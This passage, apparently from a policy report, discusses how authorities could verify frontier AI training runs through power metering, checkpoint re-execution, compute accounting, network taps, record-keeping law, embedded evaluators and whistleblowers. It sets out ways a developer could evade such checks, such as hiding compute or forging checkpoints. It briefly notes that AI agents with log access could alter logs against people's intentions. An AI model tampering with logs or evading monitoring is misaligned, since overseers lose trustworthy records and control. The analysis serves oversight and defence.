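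Data centres may also smooth their power use for reasons other than evasion. Ardestani, Piga and colleagues (2026), in *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster*, describe a Meta cluster of 83,000 chips, where swings in power use from training could endanger the grid. Meta's engineers wrote software that gives the chips extra work during the pauses, which removed the visible pulses and slowed training by less than 3 percent. Kimpson, Baker and Graham simulated similar smoothing and still detected every run, but only measurements at a real site could show whether Meta's version leaves enough of a signal. Batteries can also smooth a site's demand, though inspectors could avoid this problem by placing the meter between the batteries and the chips.

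All the results for the building's meter come from simulation, because measurements of whole data centres are proprietary. Ko and Zhu drew on published data for their model of training. Kimpson, Baker and Graham had to devise their own model of serving users and haven't checked it against real measurements. The single chip they measured is a poor substitute for a data centre. It drew about 370 watts, and the training cycle changed that by only a few watts. Before relying on the method, an authority would have to set the alarm level using recordings made at each site when it was sure that no large run was under way.

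### From a pattern to a breach

A correct alarm shows that a site is training something, which may be legal. A frontier developer constantly runs experiments, fine-tunes existing models and trains small ones, so a detector at its main cluster would go off most of the time. The method suits sites that the owner has declared to be for serving users only. At other sites, the authority also needs to know how large the run is and whether the developer has declared it.

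Total electricity use gives only a rough estimate of a run's size. Every operation takes energy, but the amount depends on the precision of the numbers and the speed and voltage of the chip, which the operator controls. An operator could do the declared work efficiently, claim that it had been inefficient, and use the energy saved for hidden work. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, by Kimpson and colleagues, measured this effect on Nvidia's older A100 chips and found that an operator could hide work equal to at least 41 percent of the machine's peak capacity without using a suspicious amount of energy.

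In 29 days at peak speed, 40,000 Blackwell chips could do 2.5 × 10^26 operations. If the A100 result applied to them, their owner could hide about 10^26 operations, enough to reach California's threshold. Under the strictest conditions in the study, which include letting inspectors repeat the declared work, the hidden share falls to 5.9 percent. On the same cluster, that would still be about 1.5 × 10^25 operations, above the European threshold.

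## Checking that a declared training run is what the developer says

A power meter can show that a cluster is training a model, but not whether the developer has described the run truthfully. If a company declares a run of 8 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the European threshold, an inspector has to check whether that computation produced the model and whether the same chips did any other training. Baker and colleagues divide the task this way in a framework adapted from nuclear inspections. Inspectors must verify that declared uses of chips match the developer's description and that there are no large undeclared uses, in known or hidden data centres.

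A developer that plans to cheat can leave a training run undeclared, so even thorough checks on declared runs aren't enough. Checks on pathogen laboratories have the same limitation.

### Sealing the record of a run

The main test of a declaration is re-execution, in which an inspector repeats part of the run on trusted machines to see whether it gives the recorded result. For this, the developer has to save checkpoints, which are complete copies of the run's state. Each checkpoint must include the weights, the running averages that the software keeps for each weight, the position in the dataset and the state of the random-number generator, because the next step of training depends on all of them.

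The developer also has to prove that it hasn't rewritten the record afterwards. It can do this with a hash, a short string of characters calculated from a file. Any change to the file changes the hash, but the hash doesn't reveal what is in the file. The procedure then has five steps:

1. Before the run, the developer sends the authority hashes of the training code, the settings, the dataset and the starting weights.
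2. During the run, it saves a checkpoint at regular intervals and sends a hash of each. The training between two checkpoints is one segment.
3. It seals the record with a final hash that depends on all the earlier ones.
4. The inspector chooses some segments at random. A developer that knew the choice before sealing the record could do just those segments honestly.
5. The inspector loads the checkpoint from the start of each chosen segment, runs the declared code on the declared data, and compares the result with the next checkpoint.

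*ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) tested this sequence on the fine-tuning of a language model with 7 billion parameters. A random audit exposed a false report of how much the weights had changed, and targeted checks exposed skipped training steps. The procedure seals the record when training ends, which would be too late for a training gate. But an authority could have the developer seal the record every week, and could then check the previous week's segments while the run continues.

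The idea dates from 2021, when Jia and colleagues proposed "proof-of-learning", in which a developer keeps records that let others replay parts of its training. In 2023, Shavit designed a scheme for governments based on it, in which chips log their own activity and inspectors check the logs. The same year, Choi and colleagues studied how to prove which data had produced a model and how to catch forged records.

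### How many segments to re-run

Suppose a run has 1,000 segments, the developer has falsified 10 of them, and the inspector re-runs 100. The chance that the inspector's sample leaves out the first false segment is 900 in 1,000. If it does, the chance that it also leaves out the second is 899 in 999, and so on:

chance of missing all 10 = 900/1,000 × 899/999 × … × 891/991 ≈ 35 percent

The inspector therefore catches the developer about 65 percent of the time. The chance rises above 99 percent with 50 false segments and drops to 10 percent with one.

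Re-running 100 of the 1,000 segments takes about a tenth of the run's compute. For a run of 10^26 FLOP, that is 10^25 FLOP, which would cost about $21 million on H100s at $3 per chip-hour.

Shorter segments make the audit cheaper. If the developer saves 10,000 checkpoints and falsifies 1 percent of the segments, re-running 100 segments still has a 64 percent chance of catching it, for about $2.1 million. But the developer has to store more checkpoints. For a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, each checkpoint would take up about 5 terabytes, so 10,000 of them would need about $2.2 million of drives at 2024 prices. Shorter segments also make it harder to catch a developer that needs to falsify only one, since the chance that the audit includes that segment falls to 1 percent.

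Inspectors could instead focus on suspicious-looking segments. Xia and colleagues ranked training steps by sudden changes in the model's error and weights, and sampled more heavily from the top of the list. When the cheating involved altering the learning rate (how far each step moves the weights), this cut audit time by 49 percent in one experiment and 67 percent in another. When it involved skipping steps, the false steps didn't stand out, and an equally effective audit took 38 percent longer than with random sampling. The researchers chose the sample sizes knowing where the false steps were, but a real inspector wouldn't have that information.

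### Forged records

Under-reporting compute may require very little falsification. A developer could declare 8 × 10^24 FLOP and hide another 4 × 10^24 between two neighbouring checkpoints. If the run were divided into 1,000 segments, the other 999 would replay correctly, and an inspector who re-ran 100 at random would have a 10 percent chance of finding the false one. Baker and colleagues suggest also running tests that take little compute on every segment, such as looking for an abrupt jump in the weights. The developer could avoid a jump by spreading the hidden training over many segments, but random checks would then be more likely to catch it.

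A developer could also start from a model it had already trained and present those weights as a random starting point. To prevent this, Choi and colleagues would make the developer generate the starting weights from a random number that it can't choose. They would fix the order of the training data in the same way, so that a forger can't arrange the examples to lead to weights it already has. They also found that a model tends to remember the data it saw most recently, so a checkpoint with no trace of the batches that supposedly came just before it is suspect.

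These defences work less well for reinforcement learning, because the model produces its own training data during the run, so nobody can fix the order of the data in advance. A developer could also write a program that appears to train a model but actually copies in finished weights hidden in the dataset. Re-running it would give exactly the recorded result, so inspectors would have to examine the code as well as run it. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have tested the defences only in limited experiments and that someone may invent a forgery that passes them all.

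### Getting exactly the same result

An honest developer's run may also fail to replay exactly, because computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can change the total. For example, a machine that keeps three significant digits rounds 1,004 to 1,000, so if it starts with 1,000 and adds 4 twice, it still has 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first and then adds the 8 to 1,000, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. AI chips add millions of numbers in parallel, and the order can vary with the type of chip or even from one run to the next. The small differences that result then grow during training.

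If inspectors accepted results that were only close to the declared ones, a developer could hide small changes within the tolerance. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, note that a few data points can be enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers. They trained a model with 1.6 billion parameters using software that does every addition in the same order on every type of machine, which makes training somewhat slower. The order of the data also stays the same however many chips share the work. Anyone can replay any step of pretraining on a single ordinary computer, even one with a different make of chip, and get the same result down to the last bit.

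Xia and colleagues also reproduced 2,100 fine-tuning steps exactly, on models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, which are much smaller than frontier models. *OVIG* (2026) argues that exact replay is difficult to deploy in training optimised for speed. However, Baker and colleagues note that Google DeepMind trained its first Gemini models on fully deterministic infrastructure, where the same machines gave the same result each time. Exact replay therefore seems possible at large scale if inspectors use the same type of chip as the developer. *OPEN-1B* shows that they can use a different type, but so far only for a small model.

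Even with exact replay, checking only a sample of segments could miss a backdoor that affects just one of the others. Donaghy and colleagues want many volunteers to check the whole run between them, which is possible because the data and checkpoints are public. A commercial developer would not publish these, so the authority would have to re-run everything itself or accept some risk of missing a small change.

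A mismatch doesn't prove cheating. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft describing a monitoring system for rival governments, lists stray cosmic rays and software faults among the possible innocent causes. An authority would need to agree with developers in advance on how to investigate mismatches, or a guilty developer could blame every mismatch on a malfunction.

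### Accounting for every chip-hour

Re-execution says nothing about runs that the developer left out of its declaration. To find those in a known data centre, inspectors can use compute accounting, which means checking that the declared workloads add up to everything the chips could have done. Baker and colleagues give a formula for the time that a declared workload explains:

chip-hours explained = declared FLOP ÷ (chip's peak FLOP per hour × share of peak achieved)

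A cluster of 40,000 Blackwell chips provides 86.4 million chip-hours in 90 days. A declared run of 10^26 FLOP at 40 percent of peak speed accounts for 27.8 million of them. If the developer can also show that it used another 50 million to serve users, 8.6 million remain. That tenth of the total is enough for an undeclared run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP, three times the European threshold.

The result depends heavily on the assumed efficiency. If the chips actually ran at 50 percent of peak speed, the declared run took only 22.2 million chip-hours. The developer could use the other 5.6 million for a secret run of 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP without leaving a gap in the accounts. Baker and colleagues therefore propose that inspectors assume a high efficiency. An honest developer with slower software could then not account for all its chip-hours, so they also suggest that inspectors help such developers improve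 their software. Inspectors could also compare the accounts with the chips' power use, but Kimpson and colleagues found that an operator can manipulate power use too.

The 50 million hours spent serving users also need checking. According to *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026), inspectors can reproduce a model's answers exactly without slowing the service if the operator avoids certain operations and records details like the type of chip, the weights and the number of requests processed together. A few hundred ordinary processors could check a large enough random sample, however big the service. But the operator would have to keep users' requests for a while, which raises privacy problems that training data often doesn't.

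If a site only serves users, inspectors could make large training runs impractical there instead of accounting for every hour of chip use. Scher and Thiergart propose dividing the chips into groups of, for example, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. The groups could still serve users, but they couldn't efficiently share a large training run. To check this arrangement, inspectors would need to see the cabling but not the code.

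### Monitoring chips without exposing secrets

Developers will resist any check that involves giving officials their weights and training methods, which may be worth billions of dollars. In *ReplayAudit*, the auditor sees the model and the data. Baker and colleagues would instead re-run segments of the training run on a "trusted cluster" that the inspectors supply and operate in a room that the developer guards. The developer monitors everything that leaves the room, and only a short result, such as whether the segment matched, is allowed out.

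*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes a design that uses network taps, which are devices that copy the data passing between computers. The tap hashes this traffic and sends only the hashes to the inspectors, while the developer keeps the traffic itself. The inspectors later choose some of the hashes, and the developer has to feed the matching data into an isolated computer in the developer's own building. If the developer can't produce matching data, it fails the check. Otherwise, the computer repeats the work and reports only whether the work complied with the rules.

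Taps are harder to use on a training run than on a service for users, because training traffic is far heavier. A tap on a group of chips serving users records little more than text and files. For training, Baker and colleagues put the traffic between servers at around 100 gigabytes a second for each tap, enough to fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds. Traffic between individual chips is about ten times heavier. Taps would therefore have to record a small random sample, and nobody has worked out how to prove from such a sample that a cluster ran only the declared program.

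Chips could also keep their own logs. A chip that runs only approved system software could sign a certificate listing the code and data used to produce each result, and count its certificates so that the developer couldn't delete one without being noticed. A feature called Confidential Computing would let inspectors test the logged data without seeing it, by running the tests inside a protected part of the chip. The UK's AI Security Institute has used this type of technology to pilot confidential safety evaluations with Anthropic.

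Power sensors reveal the least because their readings contain no weights or text. For the same reason, they can't confirm what a workload was, so inspectors would have to combine them with re-execution.

### What an authority could use now

Baker and colleagues arrange these methods into six layers. Each is meant to verify compliance by itself, so that if one fails, the others still work. The three that rely on people are the closest to being ready to use.

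| Layer | How it would work | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips sign records of what they ran | Basic versions exist but are probably too easy to hack |
| Network taps | Devices sample the data passing between chips | Need engineering and testing; the strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Sensors and re-execution | Inspectors re-run declared work and check that it explains how the chips were used | Need trusted clusters, better efficiency estimates and stronger defences against forgery |
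| Whistleblower programmes | Employees report breaches | Could start soon, but depend on employees' loyalties |
| Interviews | Inspectors question employees | Could start soon, but employees may lie |
| National intelligence | Governments gather their own evidence | Already exists, but other countries can't easily check the findings |

In a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben and colleagues propose a way to check a declared run that needs less new technology. A regulator would compare the developer's two compute estimates with a third based on energy use, and treat a discrepancy of more than tenfold as evidence of a breach. But a developer that halved its reported chip-hours, tokens and energy use would pass, because all three estimates rely on its own figures. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that this method can't detect fraud and that direct proof would require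 access to the hardware.

A cloud provider's records would be more independent, but about 75 percent of data centres are outside Europe, so the Commission would need other governments' help to demand the records. Erben and colleagues suggest encouraging developers to request the records and submit them as proof of compliance. To find undeclared runs, they suggest identifying large cloud customers and mapping large clusters, with satellite surveillance as a last resort. They think Shavit's system of chip logs could be highly effective against both inaccurate declarations and undeclared runs, but the technology isn't available and would need a worldwide effort.

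Scher and Thiergart likewise judged in 2024 that most technical methods needed years of research, though they thought physical access could often substitute for them. A domestic authority with a right of entry could therefore begin with a simple version of re-execution. It could require developers to save and seal checkpoints, then send inspectors to supervise while random segments are re-run in the developer's own data centre. This would be weaker than using a trusted cluster, because the developer would control the machines, but the weights would stay in the building. The duty to save checkpoints has to exist before the run starts. The Commission can now demand a model's weights and source code, but inspectors can't replay individual segments if the developer has deleted the checkpoints.

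### Cost, distrust and control

According to the working draft on low-trust verification, governments and companies are likely to accept a monitoring system only if it costs less than 10 percent as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 percent. Re-running a tenth of a training run would be at the upper end of that range before counting the taps, the guards and any slowdown from exact arithmetic.

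Cryptography might eventually make trusted clusters unnecessary. A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer show that a calculation is correct without revealing the data behind it. But these proofs are slow to produce. One system took 803 seconds on an Nvidia A100 to prove that a model with 13 billion parameters had processed 2,048 tokens. Without the proof, the same chip could process them in about half a second.

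All these methods also depend on chips that somebody else designed. The draft describes an experiment in which researchers sabotaged a chip by changing only the chemical impurities in its silicon, which is almost impossible to detect even with an electron microscope. It also says that nuclear arms control experts have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides can trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple devices. If AI chips turned out to be insecure, replacing the roughly 4 million that Nvidia shipped in 2023 would cost $120 billion at $30,000 each.

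An American or European regulator might trust Nvidia, which has little reason to help a customer cheat, but would have more reason to worry about Google, which designs the chips it trains on. Inspectors could re-run Google's training segments on another company's chips if the software gave identical results on both, as it does in *OPEN-1B*. If they had to use Google's chips, they could supply the inputs but withhold Google's recorded result. A sabotaged chip would then have no recorded result to copy, and the inspectors could compare the two results on a simple computer of their own.

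If chips needed a licence to run, as under Representative Foster's planned bill, the authority could also misuse the system to shut down a company. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any shutdown, or letting the authority see every licence without being able to refuse one. Re-execution and network taps don't involve this risk because they can only detect a breach, and the authority would still need a court order or a fine to act on it. But they do give officials access to companies' most valuable secrets and, if the taps are on a chatbot service, potentially to users' private conversations. Baker and colleagues would limit monitoring to clusters with thousands of chips, which would spare most companies and universities but not the users of the largest services.

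## Records that developers must keep and how they are audited

Inspectors need saved checkpoints to re-run part of a training run, and job logs to account for chip-hours. Developers already keep most of these records for a while because their engineers and accountants need them. For a training gate to work, the law has to stop developers from deleting the records, and auditors need ways to detect records written after the fact.

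### What each record can prove

| Record | Who makes it | What it can prove | How a false or missing one would surface |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute plan | Research managers and finance staff | When the company knew the run would pass a threshold | The chip reservation is older than the plan |
| Start and end dates | The cluster's scheduling software | Whether the company gave notice on time | Electricity use jumps before the declared start |
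| Data sources | Data engineers | What the model learned from, and how many tokens there were | The company paid for or downloaded data that isn't on the list |
| Checkpoints | The training software | That the declared training produced the model | The series has a gap, or a segment doesn't replay |
| Test results | Evaluation staff | What the company knew about a danger, and when | The job log shows a test with no report, or there is a report with no test |
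| Security events | Monitoring tools and security staff | Whether the protection of the weights worked | On-call messages or repair tickets mention an event that isn't in the file |
| Approvals | Executives | Who let the run go ahead, and what they had read | The signature is later than the step it approves |

Software writes job logs and checkpoints during a training run, so forging them takes technical skill and usually several engineers. A manager can write an approval in a minute and put any date on it. An auditor should therefore give the most weight to records that the developer doesn't control, such as a cloud provider's invoice, and the least to documents produced only for the audit.

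A newer weakness of automatic logs is that an AI agent with access to them could alter them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, noted in July 2026 that AI agents sometimes take sophisticated actions that go against what people intended. The logging tools themselves therefore need protection. Scher suggests one safeguard, a cryptographically signed ledger of a company's code, which would make later changes visible.

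### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to draw up technical documentation and give it to the AI Office on request. An annex lists the required contents, including the training methods, the origin of the data, the compute, the training time and the energy use. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* counts this among the duties that extend to the development stage. But the Act doesn't require providers to record anything on the day it happens. Under the Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, the documentation has to be ready when the model goes on the market, so a provider could write most of it in the week before release.

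The Act requires the documentation to be kept for ten years after release, but only by the representatives that non-European providers must appoint in the EU. The Code applies the same ten-year period to every company that signs it and sets a five-year period for records of serious incidents. The ten-year rule covers a description of the training run, but not the job logs, invoices or checkpoints that would show whether the description is true.

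California's SB 53 mainly requires developers to publish information. A large developer must publish a safety framework and, when it releases a model, a report that includes summaries of its risk assessments. The law prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It sets only one retention period, which requires a company that publishes a redacted document to keep the full version for five years.

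The RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have required developers to record their safety tests "as and when reasonably possible", in enough detail for others to repeat them, and to keep these records for as long as the model was deployed, plus five years. The amended version, which takes effect in January 2027, follows California's law much more closely and appears to have dropped that duty.

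Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Companies often delete detailed logs after a few weeks or months to save storage, so an auditor doing an annual audit in December could find little record of a training run that finished in February. None of the three state laws appears to require developers to keep a training run's job logs.

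### How a documentation audit works

Suppose a developer declares that a training run used 8 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the European threshold, when it used 1.2 × 10^25. An auditor would first check that the developer's file is complete, with an entry for everything the law lists and a checkpoint for every interval. Every large job on the cluster's schedule should belong to a declared run or a named experiment.

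The auditor would then check whether the documents agree. If the file describes a model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens, the usual formula gives 6 × (2 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, and the declaration is wrong. To hide this, the developer would have to claim only 6.7 trillion tokens, remove a third of the data from its list of sources, and change the dataset position recorded in each checkpoint to match.

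A careful forger could do all that, so the auditor also needs records from other companies. If the developer rented 8,000 H100s at $3 per chip-hour and ran them at 40 percent of peak speed, the declared and real runs would leave different bills:

| | Declared run | Real run |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP | 8 × 10^24 | 1.2 × 10^25 |
| Chip-hours | 5.6 million | 8.3 million |
| Days on 8,000 chips | 29 | 43 |
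| Rental cost | $17 million | $25 million |
| Electricity | 7.8 gigawatt-hours | 11.7 gigawatt-hours |

The developer has two obvious excuses for the larger bill. It could say that its software was inefficient and ran the chips at 27 percent of peak speed instead of 40. That would be low compared with the 38 to 43 percent Meta reported for Llama 3.1 405B, and the training software's log of tokens per second would show whether it was true. Or the developer could say that the other 2.8 million chip-hours went on failed experiments, which the European Commission doesn't count. The auditor would then ask for evidence of the experiments. Work on that scale leaves behind code, results and meeting notes, and some of the staff must remember doing it.

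Interviews are most useful here, because an auditor can ask several engineers separately what the cluster was doing in the two disputed weeks and compare their answers with the job log. Five people would find it much harder than one to invent a consistent story about bugs and delays. Scher also suggests periodic signed statements from at least five employees in different divisions. He compares these to the certifications required by the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, under which American chief executives personally certify their companies' accounts and face criminal penalties for false statements. He thinks the employee statements would do little against a highly competent cheat.

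The audit is weaker when a developer owns its data centre, because there is no rental invoice and the electricity bill covers everything on the site. Scher thinks that keeping records and disclosing them on request is easier to introduce than resident auditors and probably more acceptable to companies, but gives weaker evidence.

### Missing records and the bankers' messages

American brokers must keep their business communications for at least three years. Many bankers nevertheless discussed business in WhatsApp and text messages that their employers didn't archive. In December 2021, JPMorgan's brokerage agreed to pay $125 million to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and the bank agreed to pay $75 million to the Commodity Futures Trading Commission. In September 2022, the two agencies announced $1.8 billion in penalties against other large financial firms. By late 2024, the SEC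 alone had charged more than 100 firms and imposed more than $2 billion in penalties.

The SEC had firms collect messages from the personal phones of a sample of employees, and business messages that weren't in the archive proved the breach. It didn't have to show that any of the messages concealed a fraud. A law on training records could work the same way. If a developer couldn't produce the job log for a month when its cluster was busy, the authority could penalise it without proving what the log would have shown. The penalty would have to be heavy, though, or a company hiding an undeclared run would delete the log and pay.

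Some gaps in records are accidental. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a setting, meant only for internal use, that turned off both the filters and the logging of what they would have caught. Anthropic still had the raw transcripts, so it used its model Claude Sonnet 5 to search them. The model flagged 1,197 as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had written 757 of these, and deliberate safety testing explained all but 62 of the rest. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic could reconstruct the missing log because it had kept the raw data, but the result depends on how well its own model sorted the transcripts.

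### False records at Ranbaxy

Ranbaxy, an Indian drug company, sold generic medicines in the United States. To show that a drug stays effective on the shelf, a manufacturer stores samples at a set temperature and humidity and tests them at intervals of several months. Ranbaxy reported such tests to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), but had actually done some of them on the same day or within a few days of each other, and had kept some samples in a refrigerator.

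The FDA approved Ranbaxy's drugs and inspected its factories without discovering this. In August 2005 a former employee, Dinesh Thakur, wrote to the agency. He had worked on an internal review that found invented data for more than 200 products. Inspectors now knew which records to doubt, but the FDA did not formally find that one factory had falsified data until 2009. In 2013, Ranbaxy's American subsidiary pleaded guilty to seven felonies, and the company agreed to pay $500 million.

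The reports contained results for every required date, so they would have passed a check for completeness. But the dates were false, which an auditor could discover by comparing the reports with the records of the machine that did the tests. An AI developer could cheat in a similar way by running all its safety tests in one week in June and filing them as tests from March, April and May. An auditor who asked for the cluster's job log as well as the reports would see when the tests really ran.

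### METR's access at Anthropic

Several AI companies let outsiders see internal records in 2026, although no law required it. METR assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI early that year, and its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes more direct access to non-public information and more editorial independence than in previous evaluations of this kind.

METR then spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October, to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. METR held about 15 interviews and examined internal data such as training compute, headcount and AI use. It took no payment but got free use of Anthropic's models. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent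 evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for METR's team. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), this meant company equipment and desks for six people.

This access revealed that Anthropic was less sure in private than in public about how much AI was speeding up its research. In August, its public risk report said that AI was speeding up the work, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa (2026) in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the private version called it plausible that the speedup exceeded that factor, and METR calculated from its figures that one indicator implied 1.97. The difference mattered because Anthropic had set an early-warning threshold for automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the mid-July models posed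 a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the threshold.

Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can remove confidential information from them, as Boero (2026) notes in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say which of them depended on redacted material. Its best guess was that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, though it wouldn't have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3. Because of the redactions, readers mostly can't see how METR weighed the evidence behind this wide range.

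A committee of the British House of Commons asked about the redactions, and Anthropic refused on 4 December to give it the full report. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026), the company accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work", but said the information could help other developers move faster. A regulator with legal powers and a duty of confidentiality could read the evidence without publishing it, which a voluntary arrangement with a nonprofit doesn't guarantee.

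### Four assessors at OpenAI

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with the research groups Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) sets out the terms. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, using checkpoints, training records and reports from monitoring tools. Of the four agreements, this is the closest to an audit of a training run. Goodfire will study the internal workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

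Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the longest stated stay, in which six people worked inside OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models try to undermine their developers' control. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. This rule protects OpenAI from careless remarks by employees, but it also lets the company keep an unfavorable interview out of the report unless other evidence supports it.

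Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests, under conditions described in its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on any request for more access, though Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce will see at least one model that otherwise only OpenAI's staff can use, but it may not publish results about such models, so it would be unable to publish findings about a model like the unreleased one in the Hugging Face breach. The full findings go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

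A dispute about access began within three weeks. Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, complained that OpenAI had interpreted the assignment as "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation, as Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*. Sam Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September, and Transluce says its own terms fall short of that. Under a voluntary agreement, an assessor who thinks the access is too narrow can complain in public or leave, whereas a government inspector could go to a judge.

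### What an invited auditor can establish

When Amodei proposed embedded evaluators, he compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time. He adds that METR would probably fail the independence test that the law applies to accountants. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Money is less of a problem, since METR is funded by donations. The American nuclear regulator is a closer model for a legal duty, because plant owners can't send its inspectors away. Scher notes that it has had full-time inspectors at every nuclear power plant since 1978.

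Invited evaluators can find more than Gyges suggests, though he is right about authority. METR published a conclusion about Anthropic's warning threshold that was less favourable than the company's own. An unfavourable finding from an auditor with limited access is fairly strong evidence, because the company had strong reasons to steer the auditor away from it. A favourable finding is much weaker evidence, since the information METR received about compute, for example, wouldn't reveal a training run that nobody mentioned.

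Auditors also need specific claims to check. Cotra's *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) objects that companies don't make structured claims about safety that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify. Apollo's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes to solve this by having evaluators test specific safety claims. Records of a training run are easier to check. An ordinary auditor with some technical help could investigate the claim "The run began on 3 March and used 8 × 10^24 FLOP", whereas "This model won't try to deceive its developers" needs a research team, which may still not know at the end. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessments with detailed public reports at least every quarter. Continuous assessment would also let assessors see logs before companies delete them.

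There is good evidence that audits are less reliable when the company chooses and pays the auditor. After the FDA raised concerns about Ranbaxy, the company hired the consultancy Parexel to audit it. Ranbaxy then claimed that the reports were legally privileged, and the Justice Department had to go to court to get them. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, studied polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, which hired their own environmental auditors. The auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particles in their smoke, when the true figure was 59 percent.

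The researchers then took a random group of the factories, assigned auditors to them at random, paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund and had someone repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit, and the factories they audited polluted less. A state that requires audits of AI developers could copy this arrangement and have the developers pay into the fund. It would have trouble finding enough auditors, because far fewer people can audit a frontier training run than can measure factory pollution, and some of them have friends at the companies.

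## Insiders and whistleblowers

An auditor can ask only about training runs that somebody has mentioned or that left a trace in the records. The people working on an undeclared run know about it, and a large run needs many of them. Baker and colleagues counted 287 contributors on OpenAI's list for GPT-4, 529 on Meta's for Llama 3 and 1,254 on Google DeepMind's for Gemini. The lists probably leave out data centre technicians and suppliers' staff. An engineer can also explain why the company is training the model and who approved it, which a power meter can't show.

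The number of possible witnesses depends on how the company hides the run. In a data centre the authority already knows about, the witnesses are mainly researchers, the managers who approved the work and the staff who run the cluster. A secret data centre adds builders, guards, accountants and the companies that supply the chips and electricity. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) estimates that about a million of the 20.2 million AI chips made so far have no traceable owner, and suggests using whistleblower programmes alongside physical searches to find deliberately hidden sites.

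### The chance that somebody reports

Suppose n people know about a breach, and each independently has a chance q of reporting it. The chance that one person stays silent is 1 − q, so the chance that at least one person reports is:

1 − (1 − q)^n

If q, each insider's independent chance of reporting, is 0.5 percent, the chance of at least one report is about 22 percent with 50 insiders and 63 percent with 200. With GPT-4's 287 contributors, it would be 76 percent. But nobody has measured q for AI developers, and the result depends heavily on it. With 200 insiders, the chance of at least one report is 18 percent if q is 0.1 percent and 98 percent if q is 2 percent.

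The formula also assumes that people decide independently, when colleagues actually influence each other. Suppose the staff as a group are equally likely to trust or distrust their managers. If they trust them, nobody reports, and if they don't, each person has a 1 percent chance of reporting. The average is still 0.5 percent, but the chance that at least one of 200 insiders reports falls from 63 to 43 percent. Many employees own shares in their company, and money can have a similar effect. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) cites research showing that groups behave more dishonestly when their members share a reward, and warns that a rise in an AI company's value could be such a reward.

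Most insiders know only part of what is going on. An engineer may know that a training run is large but not that the company failed to declare it. If only 20 of the 200 insiders know the run is undeclared, the chance of a report is about 10 percent. If the company chose those 20 for their loyalty and each person's chance of reporting, q, is only 0.1 percent, the chance of a report is 2 percent.

A whistleblower's report can come too late. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, found that at least two-thirds of the whistleblowers they studied first reported within a year of discovering the wrongdoing. But even a report made eight months after discovery wouldn't stop a three-month training run. Half of the whistleblowers went first to someone inside the organisation, which at an AI developer could give managers time to delete logs.

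### Evidence from corporate fraud

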